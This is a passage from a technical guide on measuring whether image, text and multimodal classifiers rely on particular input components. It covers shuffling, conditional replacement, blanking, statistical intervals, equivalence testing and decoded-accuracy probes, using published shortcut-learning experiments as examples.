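| Training images with a matching digit | Network | SGD, worst group | Adam, worst group |
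|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | ResNet-18 | 0.81% | 14.17% |
| 95% | ResNet-34 | 0.24% | 9.60% |
| 99% | ResNet-18 | 0.00% | 0.20% |
| 99% | ResNet-34 | 0.16% | 0.08% |

The networks trained with SGD behaved almost exactly like a rule that uses only the digit, even though that rule gets one training image in 20 wrong at the 95% level. The networks trained with Adam did better at that level, but still misclassified more than 85% of the images in their worst group. At 99%, Adam's advantage almost disappeared. Vasudeva and colleagues describe Adam as significantly better for both networks. This is true of their decoded accuracies, which measure what a network has learned internally and are explained in a later section, but not of the worst-group results at 99%.

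They also replaced the digits with black rectangles. At the 95% level, ResNet-18's worst-group accuracy was 1.66% with SGD and 20.63% with Adam. A value near zero is ambiguous, because a network that gives the same answer whenever the top half is black will get every image in one class wrong.

A developer can't assume that a network trained with Adam uses both components. Shah and colleagues had already varied the optimiser on their slab data, and the networks they trained with Adam relied on the simple feature just as completely as the others. The two studies used different data and settings, so their results don't contradict each other.

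### From constructed data to natural data

The MNIST-CIFAR results show that a network can have perfect test accuracy while making almost no use of a component that would give 95.4% accuracy by itself. One clear example is enough to establish this, and the test found it in four networks. The slab data show that a difference in simplicity is enough to cause it, at least in the kinds of network studied.

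These results don't establish how often this happens outside the laboratory, and Shah and colleagues present their wider relevance as a conjecture. Their datasets are unusual in ways that make the test easy to interpret. The two halves of an image meet at a clean edge, so a tester can replace one without changing the other. Each half predicts the label by itself, so the label never depends on how the two fit together. The simple half predicts the label perfectly or almost perfectly, which leaves little error for the other half to correct.

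Even on constructed images, networks do not always rely entirely on the simple component. In another experiment, Vasudeva and colleagues trained a small network to separate the digit 0 from the digits 1 and 2. Every training image also had a coloured patch in one corner, red for the first class and green for the second. They then swapped the colours in the test images, so that a network using only the patch would score 0% and one using only the digit would score 100%. The network trained with SGD scored 66.6%, and the one trained with Adam scored 86%. Both must have used the digits considerably, although the patch was simpler and perfectly predicted the class during training.

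Results on less artificial images are even further from the extreme pattern. Vasudeva and colleagues trained networks on Waterbirds, where the task is to tell water birds from land birds and the background usually matches the type of bird. They also used CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs where the label is hair colour and the misleading clue is gender. With SGD, accuracy in the worst group was 71.95% on Waterbirds and 67.64% on CelebA, compared with 0.81% on MNIST-CIFAR, so the networks were clearly using more than the background or the person's gender. Average accuracy was much higher, at 85.74% on Waterbirds and 93.73% on CelebA, which suggests that the misleading clues probably still caused some errors.

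This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of natural images. The networks for Waterbirds and CelebA were pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, whereas those for MNIST-CIFAR started from random weights. The researchers also selected the versions with the highest worst-group accuracy on validation data, which favours networks that rely less on the misleading clue. Adam's advantage on Waterbirds and CelebA was only 1.49 and 0.55 percentage points, well within the variation between runs. On two text datasets, it was about 13 and 26 points.

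With natural data, a developer usually doesn't know how much the secondary component could contribute. The 95% that networks scored on the noisy slab data was poor only because the other features allowed 100%, and a developer who didn't know that would have had no reason to look further. The GoogLeNet experiment suggests training a separate model on the secondary component alone to find out how useful it is. If that model does well and shuffling the component makes no difference to the original classifier, the classifier is not using useful information.

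## What to put in place of the randomised component

So far, the replacement has come from a random donor of any class. Testers can also pick donors more selectively, or do without a donor, and their choice affects what the result means:

| Replacement | What a loss of accuracy shows |
|---|---|
| Donor from any class | The model's accuracy depends on information in the component |
| Donor from the same class | The model needs details that vary within a class, or needs the two components to match |
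| Donor from a different class | The component can pull the model towards a wrong label |
| Donor that resembles the item in its other component | The component gives the model something that the other component does not |
| Blank or average value | The model does worse when the component is empty |
| Noise | The model is sensitive to this kind of damage |
| Nothing (complete removal) | The model does worse when the component is missing |

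Gat and colleagues chose donors from any class because this method has no settings to adjust, so everyone who uses it measures the same quantity. By contrast, a tester who uses a blank has to choose between options such as a black, grey or average image, and one who uses similar donors has to decide how similar they must be.

### Donors from the same class or a different class

Shuffling across all classes combines two of the other tests. Let S be the model's accuracy with same-class donors and D its accuracy with different-class donors. With K equally common classes, a random donor has a 1 in K chance of belonging to the item's own class, so

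randomised accuracy = (1/K) × S + (1 − 1/K) × D

A model that classifies perfectly using only the shuffled component always returns the donor's class, so S is 100% and D is 0%. Its randomised accuracy is ½ × 100% + ½ × 0% = 50% with two classes and 1/10 × 100% + 9/10 × 0% = 10% with ten. Both figures equal the chance level, although the model is not guessing. If a model ignores the shuffled component, S, D and the randomised accuracy all equal its standard accuracy.

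The same effect produces a larger drop with more classes. If different-class donors lower a model's accuracy by 20 points and same-class donors leave it unchanged, the drop is 10 points with two classes and 18 with ten.

When classes are unequal, the chance that a donor has the same class as the item is the sum of the squared class proportions. This is why the model in the earlier example, where the classes were split 90–10, still scored 82% after the shuffle.

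Hu, Li and Zhou (2022), in *SHAPE*, measured all three quantities. One of their tasks was to label tweets, each with a text and an image, as positive, negative or neutral. Another used SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs. Given a premise and a hypothesis, the model must decide whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. Hu and colleagues report drops as a share of standard accuracy. Converted back to accuracies, the results for their "early fusion" model, which joins the two components at the input, are:

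| Shuffled component | Standard | Same class | Different class | Any class, from the formula | Any class, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tweet image | 95.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| Tweet text | 95.0% | 95.0% | 2.5% | 33.4% | 33.3% |
| SNLI premise | 82.5% | 47.1% | 47.4% | 47.3% | 47.1% |
| SNLI hypothesis | 82.5% | 47.5% | 26.0% | 33.1% | 33.1% |

On tweets, the model nearly always predicted the sentiment of the text it was given. Replacing the text with another of the same sentiment did not lower accuracy, and the image made no difference.

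On SNLI, replacing the premise lowered accuracy by about the same amount whether or not the new premise came from a pair with the same label. A premise alone reveals almost nothing about the label, and a model trained only on premises scored 33.84%, close to chance. The loss came from breaking the match between premise and hypothesis. Replacing the hypothesis lowered accuracy more when the new one came from a different class, because hypotheses contain clues to the label on their own. A model trained only on hypotheses scored 66.32%.

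The formula is also useful for checking published results. For a "late fusion" model, which processes the two sentences separately until the last step, Hu and colleagues report hypothesis scores of 7.07 for same-class donors and 60.69 for different-class donors. These imply an any-class score of 42.8, but they report 52.33. At least one of the three scores is probably wrong, or the tests differed in some other way.

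Hu and colleagues separate the two kinds of donor because their effects can cancel out in the average. For example, suppose there are two classes, and A is clear for 80% of items. On these items, A and B both point to the right class, and the model follows A. On the other 20%, A is blurred and the model follows B, which points to the right class for half of them. The model's standard accuracy is therefore 80% + 10% = 90%.

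Overall, B is right for 90% of items. When B is shuffled within classes, the model therefore gets 90% of the blurred items right, and its accuracy rises to 80% + 18% = 98%. With donors from the other class, it gets 10% of them right, for an accuracy of 80% + 2% = 82%. The average of 98% and 82% is 90%, so accuracy does not drop under ordinary shuffling, even though the model relies on B for a fifth of the items.

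This shows that cancellation can happen, but not that it is common. In Hu and colleagues' results, no same-class shuffle raised accuracy by one point or more, so no large effects cancelled out.

### Combinations the model has never met

The main objection to shuffling is that it creates unrealistic inputs. In *Please Stop Permuting Features*, Hooker and Mentch (2019) give the example of a model that uses both gender and pregnancy status. Shuffling pregnancy status would test the model on pregnant men as often as on pregnant women. Its errors on pregnant men might occur only because its training data lacked such cases.

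Shuffling an input can overstate its importance when it is correlated with another input. One study measured this effect with simulated data in which the importance of each input was known. The outcome was a weighted sum of ten inputs plus a little noise. The first five inputs each had a weight of 1, and the ninth had a weight of 1.2. When all the inputs were independent, shuffling ranked them correctly. When the first two had a correlation of 0.9 with each other, shuffling ranked them above the other three inputs of equal weight, and often above the ninth. This happened with random forests and neural networks but not with linear models.

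A simpler simulation, in which the outcome depended only on the first of two correlated inputs, shows why. The random forest learned roughly this rule where it had training data, but it had few or no examples that paired a high value of one input with a low value of the other. For such pairs, each tree used an average from the nearest well-populated region, which it might reach by splitting on either input. The forest's predictions for these pairs therefore depended on both inputs, and shuffling produced many such pairs.

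The forest therefore did depend on the second input, and shuffling correctly detected this. But the dependence was mostly in places where ordinary items rarely fall, so the score overstated how much the input mattered to ordinary predictions. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) also argues against plain shuffling, but notes that one score based on it, the average squared change in a model's output, is zero only if the model does not depend on the shuffled input. Plain shuffling is therefore a good way to look for any dependence, but a worse way to measure how much that dependence matters in normal use.

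The objection that shuffling creates unfamiliar combinations applies to drops in accuracy, because if accuracy stays the same, the combinations did no harm. In MNIST-CIFAR, shuffling the photographs left the networks' ranking perfect, although they had never seen a 0 above a truck. Shuffling the digits produces the same kinds of image, so unfamiliarity can't explain why the networks then fell close to chance. The objection is harder to dismiss when both shuffles lower accuracy.

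Same-class donors are a useful control that requires only the labels and another run of the model. They break up the original pairs but keep each component's information about the class. If accuracy falls with different-class donors but not with same-class donors, then breaking up the pairs was not enough to cause the drop.

This control has two limits. First, a same-class pair may be much less strange than a different-class pair. In MNIST-CIFAR, a 0 above a different car is an ordinary image, so the control can't test how a network responds to a 0 above a truck. Second, if the label depends on how the components fit together, as in SNLI, same-class donors remove information that the model legitimately needs, so a drop in accuracy is evidence of reliance on that information rather than of a response to strange inputs.

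### Donors that resemble the item

Conditional shuffling avoids many unrealistic combinations by choosing a replacement that fits the rest of the item. *LUCID* (2026) defines it as drawing the new value from the component's distribution given all the other inputs, which plain shuffling ignores. For a model that answers questions about photographs, a tester could replace each photograph with one from an item with a very similar question.

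*xplainfi* (2026), which describes a software package for feature-importance measures, credits conditional shuffling to Strobl and colleagues (2008). It also describes a more general version, in which the tester chooses which other inputs the replacement values must be consistent with. This is the same as conditional shuffling if the tester chooses all of them and plain shuffling if the tester chooses none.

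Suitable replacements are hard to find or generate. For numerical data, one can predict the input from the others, shuffle the prediction errors and add them back to the predictions. Borgonovo and colleagues tried this on two inputs with a correlation of 0.95. The new points were closer to the data than those from plain shuffling, but some still fell outside the possible range. Transforming the inputs to have bell-shaped distributions before shuffling fixed this. Their proof that the new points follow the original distribution assumes a particular form of dependence between the inputs. Photographs and sound tracks need a different method.

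Conditional shuffling also measures something narrower than plain shuffling. Hooker and Mentch show that in a linear model with squared error, an input's plain-shuffling score is proportional to its squared weight times its variance. The conditional score uses only the variance that remains once the other inputs are known. If two normally distributed inputs have a correlation of 0.9, the remaining variance is 1 − 0.9² = 19% of the total, so the conditional score is about four fifths lower than the plain score for the same model.

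When two components each determine the label, the conditional score can fall to zero. In the three-rule example, A always equals B, so any donor with the same A also has the same B. Conditional shuffling therefore changes nothing, and all three rules keep 100% accuracy, even sign(B) when the tester shuffles B. The same would happen in MNIST-CIFAR. Donors with a similar digit would nearly always belong to the same class, so a network that used only the photographs would seem not to rely on them.

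Conditional shuffling therefore can't show which of two redundant components a model uses. It is better for testing whether one component gives the model useful information that the other lacks.

### Retraining without the component

A tester can avoid strange combinations by training a new model without the component. Hooker and Mentch also suggest shuffling the component in the training data and then retraining, which keeps the number of inputs the same. In their simulations, these methods and conditional shuffling ranked the inputs in the same order, and all gave correlated inputs lower scores than plain shuffling did. In data on hourly bicycle rentals, temperature seemed important when they shuffled it without retraining but quite unimportant when they also retrained, probably because other inputs carried much of the same information.

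Retraining is often impossible for an outsider and expensive for a large model. *Semi-knockoffs* (2026) describes shuffling as an early way to avoid retraining. Fisher and colleagues pointed out that retraining also provides no direct information about the original model.

Gat and colleagues give an example from SocialIQ, a task in which a model is given a video, a question and a proposed answer, and must judge whether the answer is correct. A model with all three inputs scored 67.38%, and another trained on the proposed answers alone scored 68.65%. Shuffling the videos lowered the first model's accuracy by 2.96 points, and shuffling the questions lowered it by 2.19, so the first model was using both inputs a little, even though a model could do as well without them.

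### Blanks, averages, noise and removal

Replacing one component with a blank shows what a model can do with the other alone, whereas shuffling a component often gives the model misleading evidence. Murali, Puli and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Distribution Shift*, trained networks on images that joined two pictures, one above the other. The lower picture was a coat or a dress, and the upper one also matched the label. They then blacked out the upper picture by setting it to zeros. Accuracy fell from 99.95% to 50.75% if the upper picture was a handwritten digit, but only from 99.12% to 98.95% if it was a photograph of an aeroplane or a car. The network had learned to use the clothes when the upper picture was a harder photograph, but not when it was an easier digit.

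Blanks also have problems. A network may never have been trained on an all-black picture, and it may give the same answer to every one. A blank can also resemble a real value. In another of the datasets, one class had a white patch in the corner of the upper picture and the other class did not. Blacking out that picture removes the patch, so the network may treat the blank as a sign of the second class rather than as a missing input. Averages have a similar weakness, since the average of many photographs is a blur that looks like none of them. A later section describes a ten-class study of MNIST-CIFAR that replaced features with their averages.

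Hu and colleagues use blanks to calculate two further scores, based on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint reward among players. Let V(A, B) be the standard accuracy, V(A) the accuracy with B blank, V(B) the accuracy with A blank, and V₀ the accuracy of always giving the most common answer. Then

contribution of A = ½ × [V(A, B) − V(B) + V(A) − V₀]

cooperation = V(A, B) − V(A) − V(B) + V₀

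The first score averages what A adds when B is present and what it adds when B is absent. Hu and colleagues then divide it by the standard accuracy. They use V₀ because a fully blank input always gets the same answer, which may depend on accidents of training. For three perfect two-class rules, the scores in percentage points are:

| Rule | V(A) | V(B) | Contribution of A | Contribution of B | Cooperation |
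|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| sign(A) | 100% | 50% | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| sign(2A + B) | 100% | 100% | 25 | 25 | −50 |
| +1 if A and B match | 50% | 50% | 25 | 25 | +50 |

Replacing a component with a blank distinguishes sign(A) from sign(2A + B), which shuffling could not do. The last two rules have the same contributions, so telling them apart requires the cooperation score, which is negative when either component is enough and positive when the model needs both. A later section covers crossed swaps of both components, which are another way to study this.

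Noise may leave part of the original information in place, so a small drop in accuracy doesn't show that the model makes little use of the component. In *Modality Fault Lines*, Kang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on 273 multiple-choice examples that combined text, pictures or video, and sound. Heavy visual noise lowered the accuracy of one model, Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus, from 73.63% to 70.37%, while blank frames lowered it to 58.11%.

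Kang and colleagues mainly studied how models cope with damaged inputs, such as text with missing words or sound with silent gaps. They also compared damaged inputs with absent ones, using blank frames for missing pictures and silence for missing sound. They report that accuracy was 4.27 points higher on average with damaged text than with no text. For pictures and sound they report the opposite, with accuracy 1.93 and 2.69 points lower when the input was damaged than when it was absent. The direction was the same in all 14 models. They interpret this as a sign that damaged text still helps, while damaged pictures and sound can mislead.

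Their more detailed results support some of this. Under the most harmful kind of heavy damage to each input, all 14 models did better with damaged text than with none, and 12 did worse with damaged sound than with silence. Only five did worse with damaged pictures than with blank frames, so the claim about pictures is doubtful.

Removing the component completely is the most realistic test if users will sometimes leave an input out. This is possible only if the model accepts incomplete inputs, and some models, like GPT-4o in the medical test, may decline to answer.

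### Components that cannot be cut apart

A bird in a photograph is harder to separate from its background than a sound track is from a video. One option is to cut out the bird, fill the gap and paste the bird onto a background from another photograph. This editing can leave visible edges or mismatched lighting, which may lower accuracy regardless of the background. A tester can check for this by also pasting birds onto new backgrounds of their usual kind. If accuracy falls there too, some of the loss probably comes from the editing.

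The other option is to leave the images unchanged and label the cue in each one. Murali and colleagues define a test distribution in which the cue is independent of the label, which is what shuffling achieves for a separate component. A tester can approximate this by grouping the test images by label and cue, measuring accuracy in each group, and averaging the results using the weights the groups would have if cue and label were independent.

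For example, suppose half of the birds in a test set are water birds and half are land birds, and 95% of each kind appear against their usual background. If a model classifies 98% of these images correctly and 70% of the others, its standard accuracy is 0.95 × 98% + 0.05 × 70% = 96.6%. If background and bird were unrelated, each of the four combinations of bird and background would make up a quarter of the images, and accuracy would be ½ × 98% + ½ × 70% = 84%. The second calculation is the two-class formula, with usual backgrounds in place of same-class donors and unusual ones in place of different-class donors.

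The method needs enough real images with unusual backgrounds. In this example, a test set of 1,000 images would contain only 50 of them, yet they would determine half of the final figure. These images may also differ from the others in more than background. A water bird on land is more likely to be standing than swimming, so some of the 28-point gap between the groups might come from the bird's pose.

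## How to tell a real drop from noise

A measured drop can differ from the true one for two reasons. The test set is a finite sample, so another set of items from the same source would give a slightly different result. The choice of donors is also random, so reshuffling the same items would also change the result slightly. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, makes a similar distinction for language models, whose answers to the same question can vary from run to run. Averaging over more runs reduces the variation in answers, but not the error from having a limited set of questions.

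The same applies to shuffles. If each of n items gets R random donors, then approximately

variance of the measured drop = (V_items + V_donors / R) / n

V_items measures how much the expected drop differs between items, and V_donors measures how much a single item's result varies with its donor.

Either source can account for nearly all of the error. When B is shuffled, the rule sign(B) from the earlier example has a 50% chance of being right on every item, so V_items is zero. With 1,000 items, the standard error (the typical size of the random error) is 1.6 percentage points for one shuffle and 0.5 for ten. Another model might fail on 5% of items whichever donor they get and never change its answer on the rest. Every shuffle of a given test set then produces the same drop, so a tester who looked only at the spread between shuffles would report no error, although the standard error with 1,000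 items is 0.7 points.

Gat and colleagues' standard deviations come from reshuffling the same items, so they cover only the error from the random choice of donors, not from the choice of test questions. The omission matters little for VQAv2, which has 214,354 validation questions. If those questions were independent, the test set would add at most about 0.2 points to the standard error of a drop. With a few hundred questions, it could add several points.

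### One shuffle, several shuffles or every pair

For a test set of 10,000 items, the options compare as follows:

| Method | Model runs on altered items | Error from the choice of donors | Error from the finite test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shuffle | 10,000 | Full | Full |
| Ten shuffles | 100,000 | About a third | Full |
| Every pair of different items | 99,990,000 | None | Full |

The last row is the estimator of Fisher and colleagues. It removes the variation caused by drawing donors at random, but the donors still come from one test set, and another test set would supply different ones.

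For a fixed number of altered runs, n × R, more items help more than more shuffles, because the item part of the variance shrinks as n grows while the donor part stays the same. Arun, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *FORTE*, saw this in a recommendation model at Pinterest. They ranked the model's features by importance, using either one shuffle of 150,000 examples or ten shuffles of 15,000, and compared each ranking with a reference from 1.5 million examples. The larger sample's rank correlation with the reference was higher by 0.11 to 0.28, on a scale where 1 means the same order. The experiment assessed only rankings, not the accuracy of individual importance scores. Arun and colleagues still suggest three to five shuffles when the sample is small and no more examples are available.

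### A worked interval

Suppose a tester shuffles B once among 1,000 items. The model then gets 20 items wrong that it had right before, and 12 right that it had wrong. Accuracy drops by (20 − 12)/1,000 = 0.8 percentage points.

To find the standard error, score each item +1 if it went from right to wrong, −1 if it went from wrong to right, and 0 otherwise. The mean of these scores is 0.008 and the mean of their squares is 0.032, so

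standard error = √[(0.032 − 0.008²) / 1,000] = 0.0057

or about 0.57 points. The 95% interval is the drop plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, which runs from about −0.3 to 1.9 points. It covers both sources of error, because each item's score reflects the item and its random donor. It is approximate, since it treats the 1,000 pairs as independent even though each item also serves as a donor for another.

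This calculation needs the result for every item before and after the shuffle. If the tester had only the two accuracies, say 90.0% and 89.2%, and treated them as coming from separate test sets, the standard error of the drop would be 1.4 points. Comparing the same items removes most of the variation in how hard the items are.

McNemar's test uses the same counts. It ignores the 968 items whose correctness did not change and estimates how often a fair coin would split the other 32 at least as unevenly as 20 to 12. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, prefer the mid-p and asymptotic versions of the test to the traditional exact one. Both give a probability of about 0.16 here, so the drop is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

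If the 1,000 items were ten questions about each of 100 photographs, the interval would probably be too narrow, because a classifier that gets one question about a photograph right or wrong tends to do the same on the others. Krishnamachari (2026), in *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, uses the term pseudoreplication for the mistake of treating such related results as independent. The simplest remedy is to average the scores for each photograph first and calculate the standard error from the 100 averages.

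### Claiming that a component makes no difference

A non-significant drop does not show that the component has no effect. A test on ten items would rarely find a significant drop, even for a model that relies considerably on B. In the example, the data are compatible with no drop, but also with a drop of almost 2 points.

To claim that B makes no practical difference, a tester must choose a margin, the largest drop that would not matter. *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (Knopov and Shvai, 2026) describes the standard procedure. The tester fixes the margin before the experiment, calculates a 90% interval, and makes the claim only if the whole interval lies inside the margin. This is the same as running two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one for each end of the margin.

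The 90% interval in the example, −0.1 to 1.7 points, lies inside a margin of ±2 points but not ±1, so the data support the claim only with the wider margin. A tester who chose the margin after seeing the interval could always pick one wide enough to support the claim.

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), a study of how the software around a language model affects its safety scores, used a margin of 2 points as the smallest difference that could plausibly affect a decision to deploy. One of its comparisons was statistically significant but also equivalent within that margin, so the difference was probably real but too small to matter. A fixed margin allows a larger relative increase in errors when accuracy is high. A fall from 98% to 96% doubles the errors, while a fall from 70% to 68% increases them by only about 7%.

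The number of items needed depends on the margin, m, and on the share of items whose correctness changes, c. For an 80% chance of passing when the true drop is zero,

n = (1.645 + 1.282)² × c / m²

With c at 3.2%, a margin of 1 point requires about 2,740 items, and halving the margin quadruples that number. With the 1,000 items in the example, the chance of passing was only about 10%. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) gives a similar formula with 0.842 in place of 1.282, which would require about 1,980 items. But that value gives a 60% chance of passing, not the stated 80%, because the estimate can be either too high or too low to pass.

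### Counting changed predictions

A single changed output refutes strict invariance to B. In the example, 32 items changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right, so the model is not invariant to B, even though its drop in accuracy was not significant.

This conclusion holds only if the model always gives the same output for the same input. Some language models choose their words partly at random, and small numerical differences can change an answer even when they don't. The tester should therefore run the unaltered items twice and count how many answers change. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026), which measures how often compressing a model changes its decisions, includes this kind of check by rerunning the uncompressed model with different batch sizes and row orders. If two ordinary runs differed on 30 of 1,000 items, 32 changes after a shuffle would be very weak evidence that the model relies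 on the shuffled input.

Alongside the drop in accuracy, testers should report the share of items whose predicted class changes (the changed-prediction rate). In the example, this rate is 3.2% if there are two classes, with a 95% interval of 2.3% to 4.5%. With more classes it could be higher, because the model may also have replaced one wrong answer with another. After several shuffles, testers should report the average rate per shuffle, because the share of items that changed at least once grows with the number of shuffles and so is hard to compare between studies.

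Finding no changes in 1,000 items would not prove strict invariance, because the true rate of change could still be as high as 0.3% (one-sided 95% upper limit).

When many predictions change, the gains and losses in accuracy often cancel out. Singh examined 1,707 published comparisons between compressed language models and their originals, each on one task. In 145 of them the two models had identical accuracy, but in 128 of those 145 they got different items right. Accuracy hides changes in the same way when a model's input is shuffled, although shuffling is a different intervention from compression. The accuracy drop can also fail to show reliance when same-class and different-class donors have opposite effects, as in the earlier example with blurred items.

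### Rare cues

An average over all items can hide strong reliance on a cue that few of them contain. Hasić, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Which Modality Decides?*, trained a classifier to recognise handwritten digits from a picture and a text record. In 2% of inputs, a small marker in the corner of the picture indicated the digit 0. The classifier's test accuracy was 97.7%, but when the marker contradicted the other evidence, 83% of predictions followed the marker. The classifier labelled one 7 as a 0 when the marker was present and as a 7 once the researchers removed the marker.

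How to interpret the 83% depends on which inputs it covers. For a later experiment on detecting shortcuts, Hasić and colleagues started with 15 inputs per group and kept only the shortcut cases in which the classifier had followed the shortcut. The 83% can't describe a group filtered this way, because the rate there would be 100% by design. But they don't state how many conflict inputs the figure covers or how they constructed them. If there were only 30, the 95% interval would be roughly 66% to 93%, which would still indicate strong reliance.

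Suppose a tester could shuffle the marker separately from the rest of the picture. Since 2% of items have the marker, shuffling would add or remove it in 2 × 0.02 × 0.98 = 3.9% of items. About half of these gain a marker, and roughly nine in ten of those show a digit other than 0, so the marker conflicts with the digit. If the classifier follows the marker in 83% of these conflicts and still reads the digit correctly when a marker is removed, accuracy drops by only about 1.5 points. A tester with a margin of 2 points might dismiss this drop, even though the classifier follows the marker in most conflicts.

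Shuffling the whole picture also would not show whether the classifier relies on the marker. The picture also contains the digit, so accuracy would fall sharply, and it would fall about as much for a classifier that ignored the marker.

A tester who suspects a particular cue should add it to items of other classes and report how often the model follows it. To look for cues that nobody suspects, the tester can record the donor behind each changed prediction. If a few donors cause most of the changes, their contents may reveal the cue. Pairing 20 marked pictures with 1,000 items each would give 20,000 results but still test only 20 marked pictures.

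### Small classes and subgroups

Overall accuracy can hide a large drop in a small class. Suppose a test set has 950 healthy patients and 50 with a disease. Shuffling one component lowers accuracy on the patients with the disease from 90% to 50% and does not affect accuracy on the healthy patients. The overall drop is 2 points, while the average of the two class drops is 20. The tester should report each class separately, with an interval. If predictions change from right to wrong for 20 of the 50 patients with the disease and from wrong to right for none, the drop for that class is 40 points, with a 95% interval of about 26 to 54.

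Donors from the small class are scarce too, so in one shuffle only about 48 of the 950 healthy patients would receive a component from a patient with the disease. To learn whether these components mislead the model, the tester can choose more donors from that class and report the result separately.

Other useful subgroups include question types, hospitals and languages. Gat and colleagues found that reliance on images varied with the type of question, and that none of the recent models they tested on VQA-CP, a variant of VQAv2, relied heavily on images for questions about numbers. The choice of measure can matter as much as the subgroup. When Arun and colleagues shuffled 189 groups of features together in a model that predicts clicks, its ROC AUC rose by 2.0% but its area under the precision-recall curve fell by 3.8%.

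Testers should choose subgroups in advance where possible. With 20 subgroups and no real drops, about one of the 95% confidence intervals will exclude zero by chance, so testers should check a surprising result in one subgroup on new items.

### Different training runs

The intervals so far describe a single trained model. Testing a claim about a training recipe requires several models, because two runs of the same recipe may rely on different inputs. If one run uses only input A and another uses only input B, shuffling B might cause a drop of 0 points in the first and 50 in the second. The average of 25 describes neither model, so the tester should report each run separately.

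*Modality Competition* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2022) proves that random starting weights can determine which modality a network learns from. The proof uses a simplified network that processes two modalities separately and adds the results. For each class, the starting weights match one modality's features slightly better, after accounting for signal strength. Those weights grow faster, and the gap widens as they grow. By the time the network has learned the class from one modality, its weights for the other are still near their starting values. The network tends to learn from the modality with the stronger signal, but there is always some chance that it learns from the weaker one instead. The proof depends on an activation function that magnifies small early differences, so it doesn't show how often the learned modality changes between training runs in practice.

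A larger test set does not reduce the differences between training runs. Knopov and Shvai calculated that they would need about 12 runs of each of two training methods for an 80% chance of showing that the methods had the same AUC to within 0.01, even if the methods were truly identical. With the two runs of each that they had, the chance was about 3%. Krishnamachari suggests 10 seeds as a practical minimum for experiments in general. Developers can rarely train a large model that many times, and when they can't, the result applies only to the model they tested.

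## Whether a component that is not used has still been learned

If accuracy stays the same when a tester shuffles the secondary component, B, the network may never have learned to recognise anything useful in B. Or it may have learned useful features of B but given them too little weight to change its answers. In that case, retraining only the final layer may fix the problem.

The earlier layers of a typical classifier turn the input into a list of numbers, called features. The final layer computes a score for each class by adding up the features with different weights. A tester can therefore ask three separate questions about B:

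| Question | Measurement |
|---|---|
| Does B predict the label? | Accuracy of a model trained on B alone |
| Do the network's features encode what B says about the label? | Decoded accuracy |
| Does the network's decision use B? | Randomised accuracy with B shuffled |

Decoded accuracy is the accuracy of a new final layer trained on the network's features, with all the earlier layers frozen. *Encoding, Decodability, and Use* (2026) proves that information can be decodable without being used, because a network can compute two features and base its answer on only one.

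### Making the measurements

A model trained on the secondary input alone shows how much that input could contribute, but only if it has the same design and training as the original model. For example, GoogLeNet reached 95.4% accuracy on the photographs in two-class MNIST-CIFAR. *Divide and Conquer Self-Supervised Learning for High-Content Imaging* (2025) used the same pairing, and its model trained on the photographs alone reached 72.6%.

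To measure decoded accuracy for B:

1. Freeze the network and discard its final layer.
2. Take labelled items that the network did not see in training, and shuffle the primary component, A, among them.
3. Run the network on these items, record the features, and train a new final layer to predict the labels from them.
4. Measure the new layer's accuracy on further items, again with A shuffled.
5. Repeat the procedure with a control network that has not learned about B, such as one trained on A alone or one with random weights.

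Without the shuffle in step 2, the new layer could score well by using A. The control is necessary because features that developed for another purpose may still respond to B. In the table below, "high" decoded accuracy means well above the control, and "low" means close to it.

| Model trained on B alone | Decoded accuracy for B | Accuracy when B is shuffled | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
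| High | High | Falls | The network has learned B and uses it. |
| High | High | Stays the same | The network has learned B, but its decisions do not depend on it. A new final layer may fix this. |
| High | Low | Stays the same | B is useful, but the network has not learned it in a form that a final layer can read. |
| High | Low | Falls | The network uses B in a form that the new layer cannot read, or the shuffled inputs disturb it. |
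| Near chance | Low | Stays the same | B is no help by itself, and the network does not use it. |
| Near chance | Low | Falls | B probably matters only in combination with A, like the premises in SNLI. |
| Near chance | High | Any result | The model trained on B alone was probably too weak, or the network learned about B from other data. |

Real results often fall between high and low, so the sizes of the gaps matter more than the labels.

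### Ten digits and ten kinds of photograph

Addepalli, Nasery and colleagues (2022), in *Learning an Invertible Output Mapping Can Mitigate Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, made all three measurements on a ten-class version of MNIST-CIFAR. Each digit always appeared with a photograph from one particular CIFAR-10 class. Separate networks extracted 512 features from the digit and 512 from the photograph, and a single final layer took all 1,024 as input.

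The classifier's standard accuracy was 99.84%. To measure how well it could classify using the photographs alone, the researchers replaced each image's digit features with the average over all digits, and accuracy fell to 51.92%. When they averaged the photograph features instead, accuracy was still 97.44%.

They then trained other versions and tested each with averaged digit features. These are the means of five runs:

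| Part trained | Training images | Accuracy from photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Whole network | Ordinary | 51.92% |
| New final layer on the same features | Ordinary | 52.73% |
| New final layer on the same features | Digits shuffled | 65.10% |
| Whole network from the start | Digits shuffled | 88.52% |

The last row shows what this design can learn when the digits are uninformative. The original network fell 36.6 points short of that. A new final layer recovered about 13 of those points, so the features already contained the information needed for them. For the other 23 points, the network either had not learned the information or had not encoded it in a form that a final layer could use. By this measure, the features account for nearly two thirds of the shortfall, although Addepalli and colleagues put much of their emphasis on the final layer.

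The second row shows why the tester has to shuffle the digits before training the new layer. A new layer trained on ordinary images came to depend on the digits just as the old one had, and gained less than a point.

The 51.92% is well above the chance level of 10%, so the original final layer gave the photographs some weight. But this figure was measured with an average digit, which favours no class in particular, so it is not a randomised accuracy. A shuffled digit usually points to a wrong class. With ten classes, the two randomised accuracies can total at most 110%. If the network had kept 97% accuracy with the photographs shuffled, it could have scored no more than 13% with the digits shuffled. Those two numbers alone would have given a tester little sign that the network could classify half of the photographs.

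### Many copies of a simple feature

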